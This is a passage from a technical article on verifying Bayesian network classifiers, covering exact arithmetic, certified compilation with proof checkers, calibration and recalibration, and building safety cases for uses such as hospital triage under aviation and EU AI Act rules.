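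### Exact fractions, or running the diagram itself

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers. This works only if the program also reads the tables and the threshold as fractions, with 0.4 as 2/5. The whole numbers in these fractions can become enormous. In Bryant's tests, rational arithmetic took about 90 times as long as floating point with the larger exponent, and it ran out of memory in 50 of the 1,000 runs.

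Interval arithmetic is a way to get certain answers with less computation than fractions require. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds outwards, so the true value stays between them. If both limits of a posterior are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is certain. Only the remaining cases need fractions. Bryant uses this combination for formulas with both positive and negative weights, and it would suit a classifier equally well.

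A developer can also deploy the diagram instead of the network. The running program then does no arithmetic, so it makes no rounding errors. A compilation error no longer undermines a proof about the decisions, because the developer verified the same diagram that runs. In the example above, X₁ and X₂ would be irrelevant to the deployed diagram's decisions. The diagram's decisions might still differ from the network's, which would matter if the developer had tested only the network's accuracy.

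Many diagrams are small enough to run in place of the network. The main drawback is that a diagram doesn't give a posterior probability, so a system that needs more than a confidence band has to run the network as well. The code that turns a patient's record into feature values also still needs checking.

### Checking the solver's answers

A counterexample is easy to check by running the classifier on it. The answer "unsatisfiable" is harder to check because it concerns every instance, so many SAT solvers can write a proof log. Each entry is a new clause with a list of the earlier clauses from which it follows. To confirm an entry, a checker assumes that the new clause is false and applies unit propagation to the listed clauses until it finds a contradiction. The log ends with the empty clause, which can never be true. For the film rule "if F = 0, the answer is no", unit propagation alone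 finds the contradiction, so the log needs only the empty clause.

Stepka and colleagues take MiniSat's answer as the proof and do not describe any logs. With logs, users would no longer have to trust the solver, but a log would not show whether the formula represents the classifier. If the formula contained the wrong clause from their printed table, for example, a correct solver could produce a valid log for a false property. Two simple tests would catch this error: checking that the formula has a solution when no property is added, and checking that it gives the same answer as the diagram when all the features are fixed.

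### Certified compilation

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, extend proof logs to compilers that turn a formula into a circuit. (They first presented the work in 2023.) A separate program takes the output of the compiler D4 and writes a certificate, which a checker uses to confirm that:

- every solution of the formula makes the circuit true;
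- every assignment that makes the circuit true is a solution of the formula;
- the branches of an "and" gate share no variables, and those of an "or" gate are never true together, so that counting solutions by multiplication and addition is correct.

Nobody has to trust D4 or the program that writes the certificate, because the checker would reject a wrong result. Bryant and Nawrocki's team wrote one version of the checker in C and another in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They used Lean to prove that the Lean version is correct.

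D4 compiled 123 of 180 competition formulas within 4,000 seconds each, and the team fully verified 111 of the results. For seven more, they could confirm only that the circuit has no false solutions. Writing and checking the certificate took a median of 12.5 times as long as compilation. The Lean checker took a median of 3.5 times as long as the C version on all but the smallest problems. The team never found an error in D4's output in thousands of runs.

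Bryant and colleagues showed that an earlier certification method could accept a wrong circuit. For example, the formula "x₁ or x₃" has six solutions over three variables, and adding the clause "x₂ or not x₃" leaves four. The earlier method allowed this step because the formula remains satisfiable, even though it loses two solutions. If those two were counterexamples to the property being verified, the certificate would support a false proof. The team also found a similar gap in their own rules while trying to prove them correct.

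*count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) later found that the C checker gave a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. In one case, it returned 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The C checker's code for exact arithmetic sometimes discarded a remainder, and changing one line fixed the fault. The Lean checker was right every time, although its correctness proof depended on two unproved lemmas. Fichte and Szeider replaced these lemmas with direct proofs.

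Their own tool turns a certificate into a Lean theorem about the number of solutions, and it succeeded for 96 of the 180 formulas. The tool ignores weights, so it can certify a count but not a probability. All these Lean results also rely on Lean's compiler and runtime.

### The step that no certificate covers

Certified compilation starts from a Boolean formula, so a certificate can help when a program translates a network into a weighted formula and calculates posteriors from the compiled circuit. It doesn't show that the formula matches the network. Classifier compilers start from probability tables and a threshold and produce a decision diagram. The certificate doesn't cover this process, in which a rounding error can merge the wrong nodes.

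For naive Bayes, a certificate for this step could be simple. The compiler already calculates an equivalence interval for every node, and it could output these intervals with the diagram. A checker using exact fractions would confirm that the prior odds lie in the starting node's interval. For every edge, it would multiply the node's interval by the likelihood ratio and confirm that the result lies within the next node's interval. Where an edge skips a feature, this has to hold for each of the feature's values. The odds of every instance would then stay within the intervals along its path, so the path would end in the correct decision. The faulty diagram above would fail because one path reaches the X₃ node with odds of 9, and 9 × 1/9 = 1 is outside the interval for the decision "no".

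Networks with hidden variables would need more work, since the checker would have to repeat many of the compiler's probability calculations exactly. It would also have to confirm that each splitting variable separates the remaining features from the earlier ones and the class. The compilers establish this through d-separation, a graph test for which variables must be independent once certain others are known.

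Parts of this theory already exist in proof assistants. Affeldt, Garrigue and Saikawa proved general rules for conditional independence in Coq. Sargsyan (2026) formalised finite probability distributions in Cubical Agda, including Bayesian conditioning, and showed that the definitions work with rational numbers. He also proved that d-separation is sound on any finite directed graph without cycles, but only for interventions, where someone sets a variable's value. A classifier observes its features instead, and for observations the proof covers only the basic patterns: a chain, two effects of one cause, and two causes of one effect. The recursive definition of conditioning also requires every probability to be nonzero, but tables learned from data often contain zeros.

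A verified classifier compiler would need the general result for observations, a proof that its inference program computes the right posteriors, and a proof that the compiler merges only equivalent subclassifiers. Verifying a checker would probably be easier, as it was for D4, because the compiler could then remain fast and complicated without a proof that its code is correct.

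## Why a verified classifier can still be inaccurate or overconfident

With exact arithmetic and a certified compiler, a proof would hold for the classifier that actually runs. But it would still cover only the probability distribution the network defines, while calibration also depends on how often cases belong to the class in reality. In a calibrated classifier, 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 belong to the class, and likewise for every other probability.

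### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a developer needs cases with a known true class that played no part in training. Several measures are common:

- The expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases into bins by stated probability. It takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases.
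- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0.
- Log-loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability given to the true class. It penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.
- The calibration slope comes from fitting a line that predicts the actual log odds from the stated log odds. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 usually means that the classifier is overconfident.

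According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), the ECE is the most widely used of these measures. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that gives every case the overall frequency of the class is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two cases apart. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers, and this constant prediction ranked first on a measure similar to the ECE. The Brier score and log-loss also depend on how well the classifier separates the classes, so they avoid this problem but don't measure calibration alone.

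### The same evidence counted twice

For example, a naive Bayes classifier might have a prior of 0.5 for a class and one binary feature, which is 1 for 80% of the cases in the class and 20% of the others. A value of 1 multiplies the odds of the class by 4, and a value of 0 divides them by 4. The posterior is therefore 0.8 or 0.2, and both are correct.

If the data also contains an exact copy of the feature, as might happen when a hospital's database stores one test result in two fields, naive Bayes treats the copy as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds rise to 16 and the posterior to 0.94. A second copy raises the odds to 64 and the posterior to 0.98.

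| Classifier | Posterior if the feature is 1 | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.800 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Two copies | 0.941 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
| Three copies | 0.985 | 0.185 | 0.194 | 0.847 | 0.33 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | none |

At a threshold of 0.5, the three versions of naive Bayes make the same decision on every input, because the copies always agree. A SAT solver would prove them equivalent if given the constraint that the copies are equal. All three are right 80% of the time, yet the log-loss with three copies is worse than that of always predicting a probability of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9 the decisions differ too. For a positive test, the version with a single feature outputs no and the version with two copies outputs yes.

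No proof from the probability tables could reveal this fault, because the same theorems hold wherever the network is used. Suppose that in another hospital the two fields contain the results of separate tests with independent errors. The same network with the same tables is then correct, and 0.94 is the right posterior, so the classifier is calibrated in that hospital but not in the first.

A copied feature can also change decisions at a threshold of 0.5 if there is other evidence. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, consider two equally common classes, a feature A with an exact copy, and another feature that is independent of A. If A multiplies the odds by 4 and the other feature divides them by 9, the correct posterior is 0.31, but naive Bayes counts A twice and gives 0.64. Let p be the posterior given A alone and q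 the posterior given the other feature alone. The copy changes the decision only if q lies between 1 − p and (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), a region that covers less than 10% of the unit square of possible (p, q) values. In an example from Langley and Sage's *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (1994), one redundant feature makes naive Bayes misclassify one of eight instances however much training data it gets.

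### How well calibrated real classifiers are

Domingos and Pazzani asked why naive Bayes classifies so well even though its independence assumption is usually false. On 28 data sets, its average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 77.2% for the decision-tree program C4.5, and it did well on many data sets with strongly dependent features. They argued that accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold the estimated posterior falls. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and the classifier's estimate is 0.99, its decision is still the best possible.

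The error becomes expensive when someone acts on the probability itself. Zadrozny and Elkan studied a charity's mailing list on which about 5% of people donated in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001). Each letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write to a person only if the probability of a donation times the expected amount exceeds $0.68. On a test set of 96,367 people, following this rule with naive Bayes probabilities earned $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everyone.

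Naive Bayes had nevertheless ranked the people well. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training cases by posterior into ten bins of equal size and replaced each posterior with the share of donors in its bin. This raised the profit to $14,642.

Longer inputs make naive Bayes classifiers more overconfident. In *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* (2000), Bennett found that the posterior approaches 0 or 1 exponentially as a document gets longer, because the classifier treats every extra word as new information.

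Recent results show the same overconfidence. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) converted each continuous measurement in three medical data sets into a binary feature, then trained naive Bayes on the data. They classified every patient with a model trained on other patients, and evaluated the results before and after a correction explained in the next part.

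| Data set | Patients | Slope | Slope after correction | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.117 | 0.108 |

Repeating all the evidence so that it is counted k times multiplies the log odds by k, which would give a slope of 1/k. The slopes for diabetes and heart disease are about what we would expect if all the evidence were counted twice, and the slope for breast cancer is about what we would expect if it were counted six times. So large an overlap is plausible for breast cancer, because the features include the radius, perimeter and area of the same objects, each in three versions. The breast cancer classifier was also the best of the three at separating the classes. In the heart disease data, the average stated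 risk and the actual rate were both 55.3%, so comparing them would not have revealed the overconfidence.

In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, naive Bayes was among the three worst classifiers by log-loss and tended to do worse than a constant prediction. However, *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) reports that the calibration error of naive Bayes varied by data set. Correcting this error reduced costs by only 3–5%, compared with 20% for support vector machines, but the experiments used just two data sets.

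Table entries based on few records can be too extreme, which can make a classifier overconfident even without dependent features. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (2026) separates the two effects. On a data set with 118 features, naive Bayes with standard smoothing had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.119. Better smoothing of the tables did not change the ECE, but giving less informative features less weight cut it by 41%. On two other data sets, better smoothing alone cut the ECE by 32% and 37%, and adding the weights brought the reductions to 67% and 70%.

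Networks with arrows between features can represent dependence that naive Bayes ignores, but their tables are larger, so each entry is estimated from fewer records. *Accurate parameter estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2017) compares tree-augmented naive Bayes with random forests, which average many decision trees, on 68 data sets. With standard smoothing, the network's probabilities had the smaller error on 25 data sets and the larger on 43. With smoothing that borrows information from related table entries, its error was smaller on 42 and larger on 26. This error is the square root of a squared error like the Brier score, so a network could have the smaller error without being well calibrated. Cooper, Webb and Schmidt (2025), in *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing*, obtained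 competitive results with a method that is orders of magnitude faster.

### Recalibration and its effect on proofs

Recalibration replaces each posterior p with a corrected value g(p). As *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes it, a program learns the function g from held-out data after training. Garcia and colleagues used beta calibration, which has three adjustable numbers:

log odds of g(p) = a × log(p) + b × log(1 − p) + c

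For the classifier with two copies, setting a = 1/2, b = −1/2 and c = 0 halves the log odds and restores the correct probability of 0.8. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) designed the method for classifiers such as naive Bayes, whose posteriors are so skewed that the older logistic method, Platt scaling, can make them worse.

Beta calibration reduced log-loss by an average of 13.7% across the classifiers that Manokhin and Grønhaug tested and improved it in 67% of cases, while Platt scaling improved it in only half. Recalibration made some of the strongest classifiers worse. The methods that improved log-loss hardly changed accuracy.

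Whether earlier proofs still hold depends mainly on whether g is increasing. Beta calibration is increasing if a is positive and b is negative, which a developer can easily check. An increasing g preserves the order of all posteriors, so if the original posterior is monotone, the recalibrated one is too. Numerical bounds must be transformed by g, so "the posterior never exceeds 0.68" becomes "the recalibrated posterior never exceeds g(0.68)". A limit on how far one feature can move the posterior needs a new proof, because g can enlarge the differences between some posteriors.

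Proofs about decisions still hold after recalibration only if the threshold changes too. The condition g(p) ≥ T is equivalent to p ≥ g⁻¹(T), so the recalibrated classifier makes the same decisions as the original with threshold g⁻¹(T). With two copies and T = 0.9, the recalibrated odds must reach 9, so the original odds must reach 81, a posterior of 0.988. A diagram compiled and verified at 0.9 would output yes for a positive test, but the recalibrated classifier outputs no. The developer has to recompile the network at 0.988 and repeat the rule and robustness checks.

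Other methods produce step functions. Isotonic regression fits steps that never go down, so it can create ties between posteriors but can't reverse their order. Zadrozny and Elkan's binning method can reverse it if the fraction of examples that belong to the class is smaller in a bin with higher posteriors than in one with lower posteriors.

Using a single g for everyone can also leave large errors within groups. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives an example with income data, where the overall calibration error after beta calibration was 1.65% but the error along one variable was 9.59%. Splitting the data by that variable and recalibrating each part reduced the error along it to 2.11%. After this split, the corrected posterior depends on the variable directly as well as through p. Raising the variable can move a person into a part with a different g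 and lower their corrected posterior even though p rises, so the original proof of monotonicity no longer covers the corrected posterior.

### Other gaps between the model and its use

The duplicated feature is an example of a wrong graph, because the network lacks an arrow between the copies. Most such errors are less obvious. If the film network is right, the film with A = G = F = M = 1 has a posterior of 0.673, but the naive Bayes version of the network gives 0.732.

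Training data may not represent the cases that the classifier will see. For instance, researchers often collect equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes the prior odds of sickness 1. In a clinic where only 5% of patients are sick, the prior odds are 1/19. A test result that gives a posterior of 0.8, or odds of 4, in the balanced data should give odds of 4/19 in the clinic, or a posterior of about 0.17. A classifier trained on the balanced data would still output 0.8, even if its likelihood ratios were accurate.

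Conditions can also change after training. The best evidence here comes from medical models that are not Bayesian networks. In *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool*, a model of older people's risk of serious falls ranked patients well in a new population but overestimated the risk at every level, with stated odds about 2.4 times too high on average. In *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, a fracture model had a calibration slope of 0.46 among 140 new patients. Such a slope can result from overfitting to the training data or from real differences between populations. In *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, the slopes at other hospitals were well below 1, and the data were not enough to tell which was the cause.

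Recalibration on local data can correct some of these errors. In *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality*, a model of deaths from lung disease had a calibration slope of 0.88 in a new group of patients. Recalibration reduced the prediction error slightly and left the ranking of patients unchanged.

The cut-points that make features discrete are another source of error. Garcia and colleagues chose a cut-point of 127 mg/dL for glucose in the diabetes data, but when they resampled the data, the 95% interval for the best cut-point ran from 112 to 159. With the cut-point at 127, the classifier distinguishes glucose levels of 126 and 128 but treats 128 and 199 as the same. A robustness of 1 may therefore mean that a tiny measurement error can reverse the decision. Proofs of monotonicity carry over to the original measurement, because raising it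 can only leave the binary feature unchanged or raise it from 0 to 1.

Missing inputs can look like ordinary values. In the heart disease data, 172 of the 918 records list a cholesterol level of 0, which is physically impossible and means the measurement is missing. A program that applies the cut-point without checking for these zeros would record these patients as having low cholesterol.

When a feature is missing, a Bayesian network can sum over its possible values, and some proofs still apply. The posterior for an incomplete record is a weighted average of the posteriors for all the ways to complete it, so any bound that holds for every complete record also holds for the average. A proven if-then rule also still holds if the features in its condition are present. The stated probability may still be wrong if the absence of a value is itself informative, for example because doctors order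 a test only when they suspect the disease.

A classifier can satisfy a property that doesn't capture what people need. On one charity's data, C4.5 with its standard settings produced a tree that predicted nobody would donate. This tree earns the charity nothing, even though it is 95% accurate, its decisions are monotone, and no change to any feature can reverse them.

### Evidence to set beside a proof

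Each of these gaps calls for evidence from outside the model, and that evidence has assumptions of its own.

| Gap | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong graph or tables | Accuracy and calibration on held-out cases, overall and within groups | The cases are independent and resemble those in use |
| Unrepresentative training data | A new sample from the place of use | The sampling doesn't favour some kinds of cases |
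| Changed conditions | Monitoring of inputs and outcomes | True outcomes arrive in time, and for all kinds of cases |
| Cut-points | Repeating the proofs and tests with other cut-points | The alternatives cover the plausible range |
| Faulty or missing inputs | Range checks, and tests on damaged records | The damage resembles real faults |
| Wrong property | Expert review of counterexamples, and trial use | The reviewers understand the needs of those affected |

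Held-out tests give a statistical bound on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 cases without an error, the bound is 1%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 error-free cases. If only 50 of the 300 cases come from a particular group, the bound for that group is 6%. Most classifiers make some errors, so this bound is most useful for one serious kind of error, such as sending home a patient with a dangerous disease.

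Measuring calibration requires many cases at each level of stated probability. If 100 cases are given 0.94 and 80 of them belong to the class, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to show that the two-copy classifier is overconfident. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take more than 6,000 such cases. The test cases must also be separate from those used to fit g. Samala, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote a software package for such measurements. It requires a representative data set with true labels, and the calculation can't confirm that the data are representative.

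Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network being right. Instead of a single class, it outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. With 999 held-out cases, a simple version works as follows:

1. Give each held-out case a score of 1 minus the posterior of its true class.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, s.
3. For a new case, output every class with a posterior of at least 1 − s.

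In the two-copy classifier, about 800 of the held-out cases score 0.06 and the other 200 score 0.94. The 900th smallest score is 0.94, so the output is always "yes or no". This is uninformative, but it doesn't overstate the evidence, since the feature identifies the right class only 80% of the time. The result would be the same with one copy or three. The method is equivalent to applying two thresholds to the posterior, so a developer can also compile a diagram for each threshold and verify which inputs get a single answer.

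The 90% is an average over all cases and may not hold within a group. It also depends on the assumption that the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in conditions violates this assumption. Manokhin and Grønhaug mention the same assumption for Venn–Abers predictors, a related recalibration method that gave the largest average reduction in log-loss in their study, 14.2%.

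Monitoring can detect such changes. If a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 cases an average probability of 0.1, about 100 of them should belong to the class, with a standard deviation of at most 9.5. If 150 do, something has almost certainly changed. But outcomes may take years to arrive, and the classifier's decisions can hide them, since a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank could accept a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, at the cost of some bad loans. Monitoring the features avoids the delay, but it misses changes in how the features relate to the class.

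## Using the proofs in a safety case

Proofs, calibration tests and input checks support different claims about a classifier, and someone has to decide whether together they justify using it. Many industries make such decisions using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. The new process required operators to assess their own risks, choose controls and commission independent audits. It later spread to offshore oil, railways, defence, cars and some medical devices.

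### Networks that estimate risk during use

In some systems, another component acts on a Bayesian network's output, so the network has to be part of the safety case. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe such a system for automated valet parking, where a neural network detects objects around the car. They used hazard analysis and fault trees to find the conditions that affect safe operation. The Bayesian network combines these conditions with the uncertainty in the data and the detector. During driving, the system enters the conditions it observes and gets a probability distribution for the detector's safety. This distribution gives an expected performance and a variance.

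A network that covers a whole vehicle is much harder to build, because it has to represent every relevant dependency between components. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore estimates the reliability of one component at a time. It divides the component's operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", and counts successes and failures in each. After r successes and s failures, the belief that the component works is r / (r + s + 2), and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). Suppose a detector succeeds in 98 of 100 cases on dry days and 9 of 10 on rainy nights. The belief is 0.96 for dry days, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.75 for rainy nights, with an uncertainty of 0.17. The pooled success rate, 97%, would hide both the weaker performance on rainy nights and the lack of data about them. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

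The evidence for both systems comes from tests. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance present a case study, while Herd and colleagues used synthetic data and an object detector trained on driving images. *ReSonAte* (2021) estimates the risk to autonomous vehicles from conditional probabilities attached to a diagram of causes and consequences. It was also tested, in simulations of a car and an underwater vehicle.

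The network for staging oesophageal cancer described earlier has evidence of both kinds. Its developers proved that its output is monotone in most of its test results, and measured its accuracy on real patients. A developer could prove similar properties of a runtime monitor with discrete inputs, for example that its estimated probability of safe detection never exceeds 0.9 in fog at night, whatever the other inputs are. The developer would still need driving data to show whether that limit is cautious enough.

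### An argument for a triage classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a naive Bayes classifier to sort arriving patients into "urgent" and "low risk". Its three features are alarm signs, each present or absent. According to its tables, 5% of patients have a severe condition, and each sign is present in 95% of severe patients and 10% of the others. The classifier outputs "urgent" if the posterior probability of a severe condition is at least 0.1. The posterior is 0.0015 with one sign, 0.21 with two and 0.98 with all three, so the output is "urgent" exactly when at least two signs are present.

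The hospital wants to show that at most 3% of severe patients get the answer "low risk". Its argument has four claims:

1. **The rule.** No patient with at least two recorded alarm signs gets "low risk". A proof from the decision diagram covers all eight instances.
2. **The error bound.** If each sign is present in at least 90% of severe patients, at most 2.8% of severe patients get "low risk". In the worst case, every sign has a frequency of exactly 90%, and the probability that at least two are absent is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³ = 0.028.
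3. **The parameter range.** Each sign is in fact present in at least 90% of this hospital's severe patients. In the records of 400 such patients, each sign was present in 380. Allowing for three estimates at once, the lower 95% confidence limit is about 92%.
4. **The inputs.** The features describe the patient correctly. The software checks that staff have recorded all three signs, and sends incomplete records to a nurse instead of treating a missing sign as absent. Spot checks by a second nurse test whether the recorded signs are right.

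The error bound is a share of severe patients. As with the treatment rule for the three-strain disease, an error rate across all patients could be low simply because severe cases are rare.

Each claim depends on assumptions that can fail separately:

| What goes wrong | Claim that fails | Severe patients who get "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the threshold to 0.25 after the proof | 1 and 2 | up to 27% |
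| Signs tend to be absent together | 2 | up to 15% |
| Each sign is present in only 80% of severe patients | 3 | 10.4% |
| Staff record 5% of the signs that are present as absent | 4 | up to 5.7% |

At a threshold of 0.25, two signs are no longer enough for "urgent", so the classifier misses every severe patient who doesn't have all the signs. The hospital therefore has to repeat the proof after any change to the threshold or the tables.

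The second failure is harder to notice, because the frequency of each sign can stay within its range. Suppose 5% of severe patients lack the first and second signs, another 5% lack the first and third, and another 5% lack the second and third. Each sign is then present in 90% of severe patients, as claim 3 requires, but 15% of them lack two signs. Naive Bayes rules this out by assuming that the signs are independent given the class.

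The hospital could avoid this assumption by counting how many of the 400 severe patients lacked at least two signs. If three did, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of missed patients would be about 1.9%, which is lower than the calculated bound and doesn't require the signs to be independent. The calculated bound is more useful when the data on different signs come from different patients, or when the hospital wants to know how much worse the frequencies could become before the share of missed patients exceeded the allowed limit.

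Claim 1 still holds under the last three failures, because it is about the recorded signs and the decision function. But it guarantees less when the records are wrong. If a nurse overlooks one of a severely ill patient's two signs, the classifier outputs "low risk" without violating the rule.

### What standards and regulators accept

No single document covers all four claims. DO-333, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011, lets developers of aircraft software replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. Developers have to use a sound method and justify its assumptions. This approach would suit the triage rule, which is an exact requirement that a program can violate. DO-333 would be little help with claim 3, because it was not written to show that a probability table matches a population of patients.

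ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a method for using formal proofs to assess robustness, but only for neural networks. A developer could borrow its approach for a Bayesian network classifier but couldn't claim compliance with the standard.

The University of York's 2021 AMLAS guidance comes closer to covering the whole triage argument. It describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining its role in the system to deployment. Developers can use tests or formal verification to check the model, and have to justify the data separately. Claims 1 and 2 would belong mainly to the verification stage, claim 3 to data management and claim 4 to deployment.

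The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, including requirements, verification, robustness tests, representative data and monitoring after deployment. It says the assurance effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. Similarly, an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is trustworthy, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, a SAT solver whose proofs go through a separate checker would need less scrutiny than one whose answers the developer accepts without checking, though the checker itself would then need scrutiny.

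In the *ForMuLA* project of 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace found that formal methods can help meet some certification objectives for machine learning, such as those for stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They concluded that the tools still need to scale better. Scaling is also the main limit on compiling Bayesian networks.

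EASA's main guidance, the second issue of its Concept Paper, dates from March 2024 and covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue that adds symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. The wider scope could matter for Bayesian networks whose probability tables come from experts, because they don't fit easily under guidance for systems that learn from data. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the guidance on trustworthiness into detailed specifications. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA's responses were still pending in September, and that a second proposal was to follow.

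The EU AI Act would apply to the hospital more directly, because the Act lists emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. The provider has to state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system has to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article doesn't require formal proofs, but a proved rule could support the case for robustness. The accuracy figure would still have to come from data.

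These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including the triage list, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary standards first. Work on those standards is continuing.

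### Bayesian networks that score the argument

A safety case ends in a judgement about whether its argument is strong enough, and some researchers have tried to calculate that strength with a Bayesian network. The network then models how confident reviewers are in the argument, rather than modelling the patient or the vehicle. Denney, Pai and Habli applied this idea in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (2011) to the claim that a drone's autopilot correctly calculates the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

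The evidence for the claim included reliability data for the drone's air-data probe, wind-tunnel calibration, an expert review of the formula, and a formal proof that the software implements it. Every node in the network has five levels of confidence, from "very low" (below 0.2) to "very high" (0.8 or more). Denney and colleagues gave the proof an average confidence of 0.9, based mainly on the judgement of the theorem prover's developers. Each higher node is a weighted average of the nodes below it, with some random variation.

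Graydon and Holloway reconstructed this network and then changed one input, so that the probe was known to fail too often. Confidence in the final claim only fell from mostly "high" to mostly "medium":

| Confidence in the claim | Reconstructed network | With a failing probe |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 23.3% | – |
| High | 64.0% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 12.5% | 59.8% |
| Low | – | 5.3% |

In the reconstruction, the probe's reliability has a quarter of the weight at the final node, so losing all confidence in it can lower the average by at most 0.25. But the autopilot can't calculate the right angle from wrong readings, however good the software and its proof are. In an average, strong evidence for one part can offset the failure of another part that the system needs.

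Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for scoring arguments, five of which used Bayesian networks, and found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. In one counterexample, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers such techniques require. They concluded, and repeated in a 2017 journal article, that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

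Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) later tried to fix the approach by deriving a Bayesian network from formal definitions of what it means for a conclusion to be true. They report that the network gives the expected results in cases where earlier methods gave unrealistic ones.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) instead proposes that reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for reasons it might fail. They calculate confidence only if every claim survives, so the failing probe would stop the assessment before averaging could obscure the failure. The method multiplies confidence in each step by confidence in the conditions it depends on, such as the hazard list being complete, so serious doubt about one condition greatly lowers the result.

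One of their calculations is easy to apply to the triage argument. If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims, however they depend on each other. Suppose reviewers have doubts of 1%, 4%, 5% and 3% about the four claims. The probability that the whole argument holds is then at least 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby combine such a figure with the risks in both cases:

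risk = P(argument holds) × risk if it holds + P(argument fails) × risk if it fails

With the 2.8% bound and a miss rate of 15% if the argument fails, the overall rate is 4.4%, above the hospital's limit. If a failed argument could mean missing every severe patient, the figure would be 15.4%, nearly all of it from the 13% doubt. Tightening the error bound further would then do little good compared with checking the assumptions. (The sum of doubts grows with the number of claims, so Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use in large arguments.)

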